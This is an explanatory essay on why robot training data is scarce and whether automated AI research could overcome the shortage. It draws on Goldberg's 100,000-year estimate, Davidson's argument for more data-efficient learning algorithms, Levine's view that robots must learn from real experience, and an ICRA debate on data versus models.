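# Could automated AI research overcome the shortage of robot training data?

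## Robot training data and why it is scarce

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's control program on examples instead of writing out its movements by hand. The trained program, called a policy, takes in what the robot senses and outputs what it should do next. Robotics groups have recently begun to build policies much as AI companies build language models, by training large neural networks on as many examples as they can find. Examples for robots are scarce because, while language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, almost nobody had been recording robots doing tasks such as folding shirts.

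The shortage matters to people who forecast AI, as well as to people who build robots, because it could affect how soon automated AI research changes the physical world. AI systems already do some of the work of AI researchers, and some forecasters expect them to do most of it before long, with each generation helping to build a better one. Research inside a data centre runs at the speed of the computers, but people and machines can only record physical action at the pace of ordinary life. If a robot needs a vast stock of these recordings before it can load a dishwasher, the effects of automated research will stay limited to code, mathematics and office work for longer. The delay might be short if a better learning program could manage with little data or with simulated data.

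### What one training example contains

A training example pairs what the robot sensed at one moment with what it did next. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Brian Potter (2026) lists the parts as camera images, often from cameras on the robot itself; a reading of the robot's state, such as its joint positions; and the action, typically a set of joint angles to move to. A recording of a whole task contains thousands of these pairs. In *Gemini Robotics*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with two Google DeepMind researchers, the host says the company's robot policy outputs 50 motor commands a second. At that rate, a three-minute attempt at folding a shirt produces 9,000 pairs, but they all show the same shirt, and most are nearly identical to the pair before.

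Robot training data usually lacks touch measurements, in large part because the sensors are expensive. According to Sacra's market-research page *Industrializing Data for Physical AI*, a set of cameras can cost around $12, while the sensors that measure how hard a robot pushes or twists often cost thousands of dollars each.

Imitation learning trains a policy directly on the pairs of observations and actions. Let $o_t$ be the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ the action the demonstrator took, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy, which has a long list of adjustable numbers $\theta$. In the simplest version, training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total error $\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$, so that the policy outputs actions close to the demonstrator's when given the same observations. The method requires a demonstrator who can already do the task with that robot.

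Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts. The policy acts, a reward $r_t$ measures how well the action worked, and training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected sum of rewards. Each example therefore also includes the reward and the observation that followed the action. Failed attempts are useful if some attempts succeed.

A language model can learn by predicting the next word of a sentence, because the sentence itself supplies the correct answer. Video of someone cracking an egg doesn't show which of a robot's motors should turn, or how far. *From Tokens to States* (2026), a paper on world models (learned models that predict how a scene will change, usually given an action), estimates that there are roughly $10^9$ samples that record an observation, an action and the next observation, compared with about $10^13$ tokens (words or pieces of words)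 of text. A single robot that logged 50 samples a second for a year would produce about 1.6 billion.

### Where the data come from

Teleoperation produces the data closest to what a robot needs. A person drives the robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs everything, so every recorded motion is one the robot can make. AI Engineer (2025), a write-up of a conference talk, describes the pipeline behind π0, a policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, in which operators record demonstrations, annotators label them, and the labels determine which ones go into training. Each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's. Potter adds that remote control is clumsy, that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up useful. A robotics blog post, *How can we get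 enough data to train a robot GPT?*, guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year on suitably varied tasks would be a billion-dollar project.

A robot can also collect data by practising alone. This doesn't need an operator to demonstrate the task, and it captures the robot's own mistakes, which a good demonstrator does not make. However, trials on a physical robot run in real time, a clumsy policy can damage the robot or its surroundings, and a person usually has to reset the scene between trials. In a conference talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Sergey Levine notes that most robot learning systems still rely mainly on demonstrations, and presents methods for robots to improve from their own experience on the job. Levine works at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, so he knows the subject closely but also has a stake in it.

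Data collected without the robot is called surrogate data because it stands in for the robot's own experience. The kind closest to real robot data comes from handheld grippers. A person does the task holding a copy of the robot's gripper with a camera attached, so the collector doesn't need to buy or maintain a robot arm. A commenter on Levine's essay about surrogate data observed that these recordings may keep the structure of the grasp but miss the full dynamics of the robot. Another commenter thought that for a robot with fingered hands, gripper data would be a worse substitute than plain recordings of human hands. That seems right for a robot with five fingers, but irrelevant for one with a two-jawed clamp.

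Egocentric video, which people record from their own point of view as they work, requires no robot hardware and is cheap enough to collect quickly in large amounts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calculates that 1,000 people in one occupation, wearing head-mounted cameras, would supply 300 years of experience within four months. However, the video contains no motor commands or forces, and it shows human hands rather than the robot's.

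Ordinary internet video has the same defect and a worse viewpoint. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg counts about 35,000 years of footage on YouTube, much of it showing people cooking, stacking and folding. He considers it unreliable for training because nobody can yet recover precise 3D movements of fingers and objects from 2D images.

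Simulation is the data source furthest from the physical robot and in some ways the most convenient. A simulator records every joint angle and force exactly, breaks nothing, and does not have to run in real time. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of the game-playing program AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing at machine speed. Simulation takes computing time and the labour of building the simulated world. It also suffers from the reality gap, the differences between simulator and world that make a policy fail when engineers move it onto a physical robot. Goldberg says simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

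In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), he is more specific about which tasks can be simulated well. Picking an object out of a bin simulates fairly well because the outcome depends mostly on the geometry of the object and the gripper. Tying a shoelace is hard to simulate because the lace and the fingertip both deform, and the physics of friction and deformation is poorly understood.

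### The 100,000-year estimate

Goldberg also made the best-known estimate of the shortage. A person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model, a figure he credits to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The largest robot dataset reported when he wrote held about one year of data, which many operators and robots together had collected in under a year. At current rates, he concludes, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take about 100,000 years.

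The arithmetic in the first step is sound. On the podcast, Goldberg takes all the text available for training and assumes a reading speed of 238 words a minute. Willison (2024) puts the training set of Meta's Llama 3 models at about 15 trillion tokens, and a common rule of thumb is 1.3 tokens to the word. That makes 11.5 trillion words, which would take 808 million hours to read, or about 92,000 years of nonstop reading. With the 18 trillion tokens that Willison gives for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the answer is about 111,000 years. Text alone is enough to reach Goldberg's number, without the images that the editorial mentions.

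Since robotics groups usually report their datasets in hours, it helps to convert. Counted round the clock, 100,000 years is about 876 million hours. Other people's versions differ mainly in how much text they assume. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, arrives at 100 million hours using a reading speed of 300 words a minute, which implies a training set of only 2.3 trillion tokens. (He also calls this 20,000 years, which works only if the reader takes about ten hours off every day.)

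The last step is weaker because it assumes that the collection rate stays fixed for 100,000 years, when companies can buy more robots. Goldberg acknowledged on the podcast that he was "sort of exaggerating to make a point". He expects general-purpose robots eventually, with robots in narrow commercial jobs such as parcel sorting supplying data along the way. In his abstract for a seminar at MIT, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025), he states the gap as a ratio of 100,000 to one, which is more defensible.

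The estimate uses reading time to compare text with robot motion, which is an odd choice of unit. A person who reads 238 words a minute takes in about five tokens a second, so the estimate in effect treats one second of robot recording as equivalent to five tokens of text. There is no particular reason to use that rate, and other sources use different ones. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* assumes ten useful tokens a second. *Embodied AI == Unlimited Training Data*, a community post on the Hugging Face website, equates 15 trillion tokens with 15.6 years of output from a single camera, or roughly 30,000 tokens a second. Nobody has measured the conversion rate, and depending on which of these is used, 15 trillion tokens correspond to 92,000 years of robot recording, 48,000 years, or fewer than 16.

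The camera figure surely overstates how much data robots have. *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, an investor's overview from Wing VC, points out that 30 frames of a gripper creeping towards a cup hold much less information than 30 tokens of text. It also quotes an estimate from Levine that doesn't depend on reading speed. He put the datasets used for multimodal training at 10 to 100 times the size of his company's robot data, whereas Goldberg's estimate of the gap was 100,000 times. Robots have less data by every estimate except the one that counts every pixel of a camera feed as useful, but the size of the deficit is uncertain by a factor of thousands.

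The reading-time estimate also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. It may need less, since a model trained on text and images can already recognize a shirt, or more, since text contains very little about how hard to pull on a sleeve. We cannot tell which from the estimate, and I doubt we could from any count of tokens.

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how long it would take to collect 2 trillion useful tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 2. One robot working without pause would need about 6,300 years, which the post raises to 70,000 to allow for idle time and useless footage. It then divides by 1,000 for a fleet of robots, by 10 for simulation and by another 10 for human video, which gives 0.7 years. The two factors of ten are acknowledged guesses. They also assume that simulation and human video each add something the other does not. If the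 hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object, which both sources represent badly, robots would still have to collect most of the 70,000 robot-years of data themselves.

### Automated AI research in late 2026

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging results. As of late 2026, these systems are strong at coding and at any problem where results can be scored automatically, but much less reliable at deciding what to try and judging whether the result is good.

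The clearest independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credits for computing and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing conference submissions.

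The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, with overall marks of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the human authors. The agents then rejected those ideas based on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never substantially changed their approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the usage budget unused. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats.

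The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written the text. But bias can't easily explain marks that low, and a repeat on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The result may soon be out of date, and the group plans further runs with newer models. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts on narrower problems where a program can check each attempt, such as speeding up the training of small language models.

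The larger hypothesis is a software intelligence explosion, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines as AI improving AI algorithms so that progress accelerates without additional hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, counts training algorithms, synthetic data and better use of computing power at run time as software. Forethought's 2026 essay dates the start of the explosion to when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested seem some way short of that on open-ended questions.

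If a loop of automated AI research does start, it could produce better training algorithms and synthetic data, but not robots, sensors or hours of physical practice. People disagree about how much those physical inputs matter. Forethought (2026) blames the shortage on today's learning algorithms and argues that automated researchers would find ones able to learn a job from as little experience as a person needs, or less. Levine argues that surrogate data can supplement real-world experience but not replace it, so robots must keep learning from the world they work in. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that the money now going into training humanoid robots will not make them dexterous. Touch is central to his case, since the human hand has some 17,000 receptors for light contact alone (Fortune, 2025).

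## The view that better learning algorithms would remove the shortage

The most detailed case for this view is Forethought's essay of September 2026, by Tom Davidson. He was answering an objection about the whole economy: that AI companies would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and would take years or decades to collect them. Davidson replies that companies won't be using today's data-hungry algorithms by then. His argument has four premises:

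1. AI companies will automate AI research first, and this will start a software intelligence explosion inside a data centre.
2. The automated researchers will find a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does to learn a job.
3. This algorithm will work on real-world jobs, even though the researchers developed it mostly on digital tasks, because learning algorithms carry over to new subjects much better than trained networks do.
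4. Companies can record enough real-world experience for such an algorithm within a few months.

Davidson expects companies to spend the intelligence explosion training AI on research, coding and mathematics, and to turn to robots only later. By the end of it, they would have superhuman AI researchers but hardly any data on tasks such as operating machines in a factory. He calls this a shortage of coverage, meaning that whole skills are missing from the data.

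Davidson writes about real-world work in general and says little about robots. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already applied similar reasoning to them in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks engineers are well on the way to solving robot hardware and that the remaining problem is mainly machine learning. He suggests combining models pretrained on other data with simulation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and considers it very likely that hundreds of millions of automated researchers would work out how to do this. The roboticist Eric Jang argued in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024) that if robots and language models pose the same engineering problems, general-purpose AI should arrive in both at roughly the same time. Both men assume adequate hardware, an assumption that Brooks and other critics do not share.

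Estimates differ on whether automated research would set off an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows, and concludes that software has probably improved faster. In a simple economic model, that is enough for progress to keep accelerating. But Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Even if Naam is right, the rest of Davidson's argument could hold, because automated researchers might still find a better learning algorithm, only later.

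Even in Davidson's scenario, the explosion starts with a fairly modest speed-up. He supposes that AI multiplies research labour by ten, and that labour accounts for about half of software progress and computing power for the rest. Software would then improve about $10^{0.5} \approx 3$ times as fast as before.

### Why an algorithm might transfer when a trained network does not

Neural networks tend to do badly at tasks unlike the ones they trained on, and people often cite this as a reason to doubt that AI from a data centre could do physical work. Davidson replies that people who make this objection confuse a trained network with the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's training procedure can produce a strong chess network and, starting from scratch, a strong Go network.

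A learning algorithm $A$ takes a dataset $D$ and produces a network with parameters $\theta = A(D)$. The network trained on chess, $A(D_{\text{chess}})$, doesn't generalise to Go, because it doesn't play Go well. The algorithm does generalise if the same $A$, unchanged, produces a network $A(D_{\text{Go}})$ that plays Go well.

Experiments partly support this view. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL searches for a reinforcement learning rule automatically. Simulated agents learn to play games using a candidate rule, and an outer training process adjusts the rule to raise their scores. The researchers ran the search on 57 Atari games, then used the resulting rule, unchanged, to train agents on games not used in the search. The rule matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. According to a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning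 algorithms* (2026), a second search over more varied environments produced a stronger rule.

The variety seems to matter. An earlier method searched for learning rules on toy problems, and *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) describes a "significant generalization gap" when researchers applied those rules to unfamiliar environments. Hand-designed algorithms can be general too. Dreamer, the subject of *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, performed well on over 150 tasks with the same settings and learned to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*. But all these tests took place inside computers, so they provide little evidence about whether a rule that works on Atari games would work on a robot arm.

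Davidson also needs something stronger than transfer in this sense. An algorithm has transferred to laundry if it can become competent at laundry, however many examples it needs, but it solves the shortage of robot training data only if it needs few.

A learning algorithm could transfer well from chess to folding laundry and still be of no practical use there if it needed as much data as AlphaZero. The rules of chess and Go fit into a short computer program that simulates the games perfectly. DeepMind's Go-playing AI could therefore play millions of games against itself, as Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* recounts. Nobody has an exact simulator for folding shirts, and a robot that took three minutes per shirt would need 5.7 years of nonstop work to make a million attempts.

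Davidson's other main example is the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Engineers developed it for text, but it also works for images, audio and robot control. Models that use it still need more data than humans do. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot learning to develop as language models did, with imitation learning on very large datasets and then reinforcement learning in simulation. In his history of language models since GPT-2, architecture mostly matters less than data, scale and training objectives.

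The human brain is the essay's best remaining example of an algorithm that kept its low data needs in new subjects. Davidson points out that evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, and that people now use it for string theory. But that transfer went from physical skills to abstract ones, and robotics would need the reverse. Animals were controlling bodies for hundreds of millions of years before anyone did mathematics, so an algorithm that researchers had selected for mathematics and coding might lack whatever makes physical learning efficient in animals. Researchers did adapt the Transformer from text to robots, which shows that transfer in that direction is possible, but it is weak evidence about how much robot data the next algorithm would need.

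### Four routes to learning from less data

Davidson lists four ways to reach human-level sample efficiency and expects some combination of them to work.

The most direct route is a better algorithm for training a network from scratch. People can learn from little data, whereas current language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Davidson is unsure whether this route will close the gap, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shares this doubt in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he suggests that companies have mostly broadened and improved their data. If so, automated researchers would have little existing progress in sample efficiency to speed up.

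Forethought's 2025 report cites an analysis of Atari games in which the amount of data needed to reach a given score halved every 10 to 18 months. Closing a gap of five to six orders of magnitude would take 17 to 20 halvings, or 14 to 30 years at that pace. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At ten times the old speed, closing the gap would take between one and a half and three years. This calculation is crude, since Atari may be a poor guide to other tasks and the token count leaves out everything that people learn through their eyes and hands. Still, it suggests that human-level efficiency would be hard to reach in a single year, even at that speed.

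In-context learning may be more promising. A language model can learn a new task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters, and Davidson considers this much more sample-efficient than training from scratch. He imagines a future system that learns a whole job this way. He thinks the system would need to store what it learns as internal numerical representations instead of words (known as neuralese), and that it would plausibly need an architectural change as large as the Transformer.

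Robots would demand a lot of such a system, because 20 hours of practice at 50 motor commands a second comes to 3.6 million steps, each with its own camera images. The argument that learning algorithms transfer is also weakest for this route, because the algorithm is itself part of a trained network and so could generalise poorly, as trained networks do. Davidson acknowledges that in-context learning falls somewhere between an algorithm and a trained network, but it is one of his preferred routes, and he relies on it more confidently than on training from scratch.

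Synthetic data would help, for Davidson's purposes, because an AI that practised mostly on data it had generated itself might need only a little real data. One of his examples is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead, so it learns more from each real move. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed also want better learning algorithms, but they call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience. They think a better algorithm would make real experience more valuable rather than replace it.

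If all of this fails, Davidson suggests that automated researchers could search in parallel for an alternative to deep learning, though this is more a hope than an explanation of how they would find one. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that automated researchers would probably be worse at finding new paradigms. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested never substantially changed their approach, which fits Reed's worry, although they were far weaker than the ones Davidson has in mind.

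### Testing on digital tasks first

Davidson proposes a procedure for finding a learning algorithm that transfers to new tasks. Researchers would develop it on some digital tasks, measure how well it learned other digital tasks and a few physical ones, and repeat until it did well on both. They might, for example, develop it on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learned *World of Warcraft*, accounting software or a government IT system. AI companies could measure transfer directly and adjust the algorithm, whereas human learning evolved without any test of whether it would work for algebra.

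They could also build virtual tasks that resemble physical ones. The reality gap can ruin the policy a network learns in simulation, but a simulator that is wrong about friction can still be useful for choosing a learning algorithm, because researchers want to know how quickly the algorithm adapts to whatever friction it meets. They could generate thousands of different worlds, none of them accurate, and keep the algorithm that learned fastest across them.

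Digital tasks have conveniences that physical work lacks. A program can restart a failed task instantly, record everything that happened and often score the result. An algorithm might come to depend on these conveniences without anyone noticing until it was tested on a robot. The physical tests are therefore important even though they are few, and Davidson doesn't say how many would be enough.

Physical tests might be practical if the algorithm learns as quickly as he expects. Suppose researchers had 100 candidate algorithms and gave each one 20 hours of practice on each of ten physical tasks. This would take 20,000 robot-hours, or a little over eight days for 100 robots working round the clock, ignoring breakdowns and the time people spend resetting the scene. If each algorithm needed 2,000 hours per task, the same tests would take more than two years. Physical testing is therefore quick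 for algorithms that already learn quickly, but very slow for the ones researchers would be trying to improve along the way.

### Four months of recordings

Davidson's figure of 300 years of experience in four months is based on 1,000 people in each job, who would record their screens and wear head cameras. At 40 hours a week for 17 weeks, they would record 680,000 hours of experience, or 340 working years of 2,000 hours each.

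This is plenty if the new algorithm learns as efficiently as a person. A two-year apprenticeship takes about 4,000 hours, so the recordings would contain 170 apprenticeships' worth of work. The algorithm could be a hundred times less efficient than an apprentice and still have enough. For comparison, the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. Companies have begun to collect data in the way Davidson describes. In May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps so that the company could sell the recordings.

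The figure for one job is modest, but covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people and produce 680 million hours of recordings, about three-quarters of the 876 million hours in Goldberg's 100,000-year estimate. The dataset would be enormous even by today's standards, but most of it would be video of people, while Goldberg's estimate was for robot data.

A screen recording of office work can include keystrokes and mouse clicks, so it shows both what the worker saw and what the worker did. A head camera shows what a worker sees but records no forces or motor commands, so it supplies only the first half of a robot training example as Potter describes it. Human apprentices have the same problem when they watch an expert, and they solve it by practising. A robot would presumably have to practise too. Davidson's arithmetic leaves out that practice, and the plan could take much longer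 if a robot needed thousands of hours of it for each skill.

Davidson worries more that companies may refuse to hand over data that gives them an advantage over competitors, even when all of them would gain from sharing. In his example, three sandwich companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, of which the holdout would take $4, leaving the two sellers with $1 between them, half of what they had before. Even if all three agreed to sell for $3 each, any one of them could earn $4 by backing out. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. He expects many companies to accept a different deal, in which an AI company trains a system on a company's data for that company's use alone, although the AI would learn more slowly than if companies pooled their data. Skills specific to one role would also take longer to learn,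 because the AI would have to shadow the person who does the job.

### The forecast and its concessions

Davidson guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion, but this does not include the time needed to manufacture robots. Aschenbrenner allows a few years for solving the remaining machine-learning problems, testing in the physical world and building the first robots in quantity. His estimate is more plausible for physical jobs, because a company with a perfect cleaning policy still needs robots to carry it out.

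Davidson also concedes that data could slow progress much earlier. A shortage of examples of good research judgement might significantly delay the automation of AI research itself. Once the explosion began, AI systems would understand their own inventions less well than older techniques, because people would not have written millions of explanations of them. As the systems overtook human experts, they would also run out of people to learn from. Davidson would be surprised if these effects more than doubled the explosion's length.

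A reader's comment on the essay suggests that the explosion might not start until AI already learns about as efficiently as people. Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth trying from a fairly small number of experiments, and they have to keep updating it as the field moves. If automated researchers need the same ability, AI must acquire it before the explosion rather than through it. Davidson answers in the essay that AI could match human researchers overall while still learning less efficiently, by relying on speed, numbers and knowledge, and by having people do the parts of the work where data are scarce.

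Limited computing power might also keep automated researchers from finding the algorithm that robots need. Some algorithms show little benefit in small experiments but a large one in big training runs, so researchers who could run only small experiments might overlook them. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, gives the Transformer as an example. In September Davidson wrote that this problem could "very plausibly" block an intelligence explosion, though he classed it as a shortage of computing power, not of data. By November, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thought the effect was probably small, based on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress. He asked the companies to publish the figures that would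 show whether he is right.

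## The view that robots must learn from real-world experience

Davidson's plan relies mostly on recordings of people, with little practice by robots. A year before he published it, Sergey Levine had argued that such recordings cannot take the place of a robot's own experience, and that larger AI models make the problem worse. He set out the argument in an essay called "Sporks of AGI" (2025), about simulation, human video and handheld grippers. (A spork is a poor substitute for both a spoon and a fork.)

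### Why a stronger model may learn less from surrogate data

Levine argues that surrogate data helps only with behaviour that meets three conditions:

- The behaviour works on the robot.
- The surrogate can show it.
- The model cannot tell the surrogate from the real thing.

Opening a jar illustrates all three. A person on video may roll the lid between finger and thumb, which a two-jawed clamp can't do. A robot whose wrist turns full circle could unscrew the lid in one motion, but no human video shows that. Even when a movement suits both bodies, the model is trained on images of human hands and then receives images of metal jaws when it controls the robot. If it distinguishes between the two, it may learn how hands move without learning how to control the jaws.

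Surrogate data, such as video, is useful only for behaviours that work on the robot, that the surrogate can show, and for which the model can't distinguish the surrogate from the robot. More hours of video can provide more examples of these behaviours but can't widen their range. A stronger model distinguishes the two in more cases, so the range narrows. This is awkward for robotics companies, which usually expect larger models to generalise better.

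Engineers can try to hide the differences, for example by editing the hands out of a video. Levine calls this "lobotomizing" the model because it removes information that a capable model could have used. Engineers also have to guess which differences matter.

The third condition is the weak point, because a model can tell two sources apart and still apply what it learned from one to the other. One reader of the essay pointed out that language models do this across many languages, and suggested that robot training lacks variety because it often has only two domains, simulated and real. Another reader proposed a test that would be more informative than arguing about the diagram. It would train a model on a growing share of synthetic data, check whether performance falls, and then check whether better simulation prevents the fall.

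### Surrogates as a supplement

Levine still wants to use surrogate data, but alongside real robot experience. In Patel's interview with him, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he imagines two people who each watch a year of assorted sport. One knows from the start that they must play tennis, and the other finds out only afterwards. The first would get far more from the recordings. Levine expects a model that has already controlled robots to get more from video for the same reason.

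Patel asked why simulators work so well for pilots. Levine replied that pilots know they will be responsible for a few hundred passengers, so they practise with the real aircraft in mind. A model trained on simulated and real tasks is instead trained to do well at both. Patel then suggested training the model to choose whatever simulated practice most improved its real-world performance. Levine answered that this still depends on being able to train for real-world performance. Davidson's search for a better learning algorithm also depends on this, although he thinks a few physical tests would be enough.

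Levine also makes a more general point about synthetic experience. It lets a robot rehearse and compare possible actions, but "information about the world needs to get injected into the system" from somewhere. Information theory has a precise version of this. If a model learns about the world $W$ only from real data $D$, and then generates synthetic data $Y$, then

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;D),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The synthetic data cannot contain more information about the world than the real data did.

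This limit is less restrictive than it seems, because a learner may not have used all the information in $D$. AlphaZero, for example, needed no information about chess beyond the rules. Nobody knows how much of what a robot needs to learn could be inferred from known physics and existing text and video, and automated researchers might be good at inferring it.

### How much real data is enough

The main objection to Levine's essay is that it doesn't address how much real-world experience a robot needs. The reader who raised this called the essay close to a tautology, since the best thing to train on is obviously the thing itself. The reader noted that tennis players build most of their skill through drills before moving on to strong opponents. Someone who appears to be Levine joked in reply that half the people who found the essay obvious thought it obviously right and the other half thought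 it obviously wrong, but gave no estimate.

Levine came closer to answering in the interview, when Patel asked whether he would need 100 or 1,000 times more data. He said that nobody knows, though robotics probably needs as much experience as language does. He prefers to ask how much data a robot needs before it can do useful work, because after that it can collect more while it works.

Patel also asked why Physical Intelligence didn't hire 100 times as many operators. Levine said that more of the same data would teach the robots more tasks, but that making them fast, reliable and able to handle unusual situations might require different data. His team did not yet know what kind.

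Eric Jang used to think that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, says he has changed his mind. He now thinks that a model can learn broadly from surrogate data and then learn to control a particular robot from a small amount of real data. He gives rough sizes for the datasets that companies use in 2026:

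| Kind of data | Hours |
|---|---|
| Egocentric video | millions |
| Handheld grippers | hundreds of thousands |
| Teleoperated robots, of several types | tens of thousands |
| High-quality demonstrations on the specific robot | fewer than ten |

This mixture contains about 100 times as much egocentric video as teleoperation, so "supplement" is a poor description of the video's role. But it also includes tens of thousands of hours on real robots, and Jang doesn't show what would happen without them. His figures are consistent with Levine's claim that real data is necessary, but they suggest that the necessary amount is modest. A hundred teleoperated robots could record 30,000 hours in 38 eight-hour days.

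Jang also reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are starting to do robot tasks quite competently without specialised training. He doesn't say how much robot data, if any, their developers used.

### Putting robots to work first

Goldberg and Levine agree that robots at work should supply the training data. However, general-purpose robots would have to exist before they could collect the varied data needed to build them. Factories already run thousands of robots around the clock, but they save little of the data, and most of it would show the same weld or paint job repeated.

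Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for customers. Engineers would divide a task into modules, such as one that locates a parcel, one that plans a path to it and one that calculates the joint angles. They could then test and repair each module separately. Learned components would handle the parts that engineers cannot specify well. Once the robots were earning money, engineers would use recordings of their work to improve them and teach them related skills.

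His examples are Waymo's robot taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Human operators help both when they get stuck. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data, which the company has used to move from sorting packages to stacking them.

At that average rate, reaching 100,000 years of data would take another 18,000 years. If the total doubled every year instead, it would take a little over 12 years. The existing 22 years of data amount to about 193,000 hours, already more than the teleoperation data in Jang's mixture. But nearly all of it shows parcels, and data from a large fleet doing one job can't replace data from a smaller fleet doing many different jobs.

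Self-driving cars also show how slow this process can be. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in which safety and practical constraints limited how quickly developers could learn from each round of driving. Levine expects household robots to progress faster, partly because a robot can drop a sock, pick it up and learn from the mistake, whereas a car often can't undo its mistakes. He also thinks today's models have enough common sense to foresee some mistakes without making them first.

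People working with robots can supply more training data. While developing a policy called π0.5, Levine's team found that once the robot was fairly competent, they could improve it by telling it in words what to do next, such as "put the cup in the sink". This is much easier than controlling every movement remotely.

### The debate over data and models

In May 2025 Goldberg moderated a debate at ICRA, a robotics conference in Atlanta, on whether data will solve robotics and automation. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published it in the journal *Science Robotics* as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. The opposing side argued for models in the older sense of equations and physical principles that engineers write down. Grassmann (2025) reports in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that the six speakers defended assigned positions and all personally favoured some mixture of the two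 approaches, so the debate is more useful for its arguments than as a poll.

Russ Tedrake of MIT, arguing for the data-driven approach, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes without being programmed to. His colleague Daniela Rus argued that first principles cannot describe tasks such as folding laundry. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that her laboratory records volunteers cooking while sensors measure their fingertip pressure, gaze and muscle movements. These recordings are still surrogate data, but they capture some of the forces that a head camera misses.

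Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL replied that only new data adds information, so collecting more of the same is wasteful. Frank Park of Seoul National University objected to the cost and warned that a system that works more than 99 percent of the time can still fail catastrophically in rare situations. Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, described intelligence as a combination of data and prior knowledge and asked how much of one could replace the other.

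Kaelbling's question matters for automated research because AI systems could help write software with the laws of motion built in, so that a robot doesn't have to learn them from examples. The case for models therefore leaves more room for a software solution than Levine's case does. But such software may not help with laundry and other soft materials, which are also hard to simulate.

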